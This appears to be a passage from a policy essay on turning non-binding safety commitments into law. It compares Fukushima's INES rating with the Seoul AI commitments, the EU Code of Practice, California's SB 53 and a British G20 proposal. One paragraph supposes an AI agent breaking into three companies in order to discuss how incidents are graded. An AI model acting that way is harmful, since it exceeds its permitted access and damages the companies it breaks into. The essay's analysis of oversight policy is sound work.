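An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Japan's regulator first rated the accident at level 4. By 18 March it had rated the affected reactors separately, most of them at level 5. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, pointed out that radioactivity from the different buildings was a collective hazard. On 12 April the regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 7, the highest level.

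The last change depended on arithmetic. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) gives the new estimates as 1.3 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of iodine-131 and 6.1 × 10¹⁵ of caesium-137. INES converts releases to an equivalent amount of iodine and counts each becquerel of caesium-137 as 40 of iodine:

1.3 × 10¹⁷ + 40 × (6.1 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷ becquerels

Level 7 starts at a few times 10¹⁶, so the estimate was well above the threshold. Because the scale stops at 7, Fukushima and Chernobyl have the same rating, although the Japanese government put Fukushima's release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's in METI's *INES Rating on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011).

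The rating gave officials and journalists everywhere a quick idea of how bad the accident was, even if they knew no Japanese or reactor physics. It was much less useful for following events. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) explains that the rating rose from 5 to 7 because of new data on the release, not new conditions at the plant, but a jump like that makes it look as if the plant is getting worse. Merrifield, writing two weeks later, noted that the announcement had increased fears that the situation would deteriorate.

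The OECD's five severity levels for AI incidents could cause the same confusion. If one AI agent breaks into three companies, each break-in might be reported as an "incident" even though together they amount to a "serious incident". Each rating should have a date, and any change should come with a note on whether something new has happened or investigators have only learned more. Governments should also send the first warning before they try to grade the event. Japan took a month to reach its final level, and people downwind needed a warning sooner than that.

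### From Seoul to California and Brussels

In AI, too, some voluntary commitments have become rules. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies voluntarily committed to assess the risks of their most capable models, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

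*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the companies' commitments back to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The Chinese company Zhipu AI joined these commitments even though China did not sign the governments' declaration at Seoul. A non-binding format can therefore include a rival country's companies when its government stays out.

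Parts of the commitments now have counterparts in law:

| Seoul commitment | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | Assess them and report to the AI Office | Publish summaries of assessments |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define which risks are acceptable | Explain in the framework how the company sets thresholds |
| Do not develop or deploy if the risk stays too high | Proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable | No general ban, but a large developer must follow its own framework |
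| Publish a safety framework | Send it to the AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Publish it |

The third row matters most. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. So the Seoul promise to stop is enforceable there only if the company has written it into its framework, and a lawyer might well advise the company to write something vaguer.

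California's SB 53 grew fairly directly out of a voluntary practice. Its opening findings note that major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Legislators therefore made the practice compulsory.

The European link is weaker. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the commitments can't have caused the law. They could only have influenced the code that fills in its details.

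SB 53 also gives some support to the criticism that soft law locks in a weak baseline. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, which passed a year later, requires much less. The companies' voluntary practice may have made the lighter law look sufficient. But Newsom might have vetoed any stricter bill, which would have left California with no law at all.

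### Did the companies keep their word?

All three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI) were among the eight companies that had not published a safety framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Publication is the easiest promise to check. Outsiders can't know whether a company would abandon a profitable model that reached its threshold until that happens.

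*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found similar results for an earlier set of commitments. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on what each company had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also get zero. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but a foreign government can rely very little on a promise that nobody can check. The Hiroshima reports have the same problem because they are unverified.

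Legal deadlines seem to have had more effect than the original promises, since the leading developers expanded their frameworks as American and European rules approached. But the frameworks that companies published gave regulators documents to compare when they wrote the rules. The Chinese signatories faced no comparable law at home, and their voluntary step has so far led to no firmer commitments.

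### Britain's reverse order

Britain now proposes to agree on international principles first and consider a national law afterwards. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham, the prime minister, wanted to present Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. On 30 November he named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI.

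The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain wants the G20 to agree to the compact at its summit in November 2027. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before this month's G20 meeting in Miami. The government has not said whether the compact would be legally binding, but G20 agreements normally are not.

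When MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI law in September. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators, and it has set no timetable for a bill.

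One reason to take the non-binding step first is that a national law written before it might define "incident" or "frontier model" differently from other countries' laws, and Britain would then have to amend or defend it. Britain is also a small market for frontier AI compared with the United States or the EU, so a developer might delay a product there rather than meet a requirement no other country has.

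But the British government has said it plans to wait for the summit before legislating, which is the kind of delay that critics of soft law warn about. Even if the summit succeeds, a bill could then hardly become law before 2028. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, whose president opposed global AI rules last month. One reluctant member could weaken or block the text, and Britain would have gone a year without a compact or a law.

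Prime Minister Burnham's own warnings make waiting harder to justify. He fears that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

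Britain would also be in an odd negotiating position, because it would be asking others for independent checks when AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. A short law could fix that now by giving AISI a right of access. The law might also require developers to report serious incidents, and leave the definitions to regulations that ministers could change once the G20 agreed on common ones. That would keep most of the benefit of waiting, and Britain could then show other governments how the second and third guardrails work in practice.

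### How much can these cases prove?

The table adds the glossary that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2015.

| Non-binding text | What became binding | Time taken | What pushed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance lexicon, 2018 | National reporting rules in Singapore and the United Kingdom that use the later format | Over 7 years | Regulators with existing powers |
| Nuclear notification guidelines, 1985 | Treaty of 1986 | 21 months | Chernobyl |
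| Nuclear safety standards, from the 1970s | General duties in a 1994 treaty | About two decades | Chernobyl, slowly |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, in effect from January 2026 | 19 months | A state legislature |
| Nuclear powers' glossary, 2015 | Nothing so far | 11 years and counting | Nothing |

In the two fastest cases, the earlier text was specific enough to copy and someone was ready to make it binding. The pressure to do so came from Chernobyl and the California legislature. The nuclear glossary was precise too, but no one was trying to write a treaty that needed it. On this evidence, a non-binding text has a good deal of influence on what a later rule contains, but much less on whether governments adopt one.

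No government in these cases dropped a binding proposal that was ready for signature because a non-binding text existed. This is weak evidence that non-binding texts don't delay binding ones, since proposals that officials never wrote would not appear in the record. The sample is also biased towards success, because a lexicon that contributed to British law is easier to find than one that was forgotten.

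Only the two nuclear treaties created duties between rival states. The notification treaty is the closer precedent for an AI incident channel, and it is encouraging that the United States and the Soviet Union both helped draft it during the Cold War. It requires countries to warn each other about accidents but does not limit the reactors they may build, so it is not a precedent for the mutual limits on AI development that some hope "safety in parallel" will eventually lead to.
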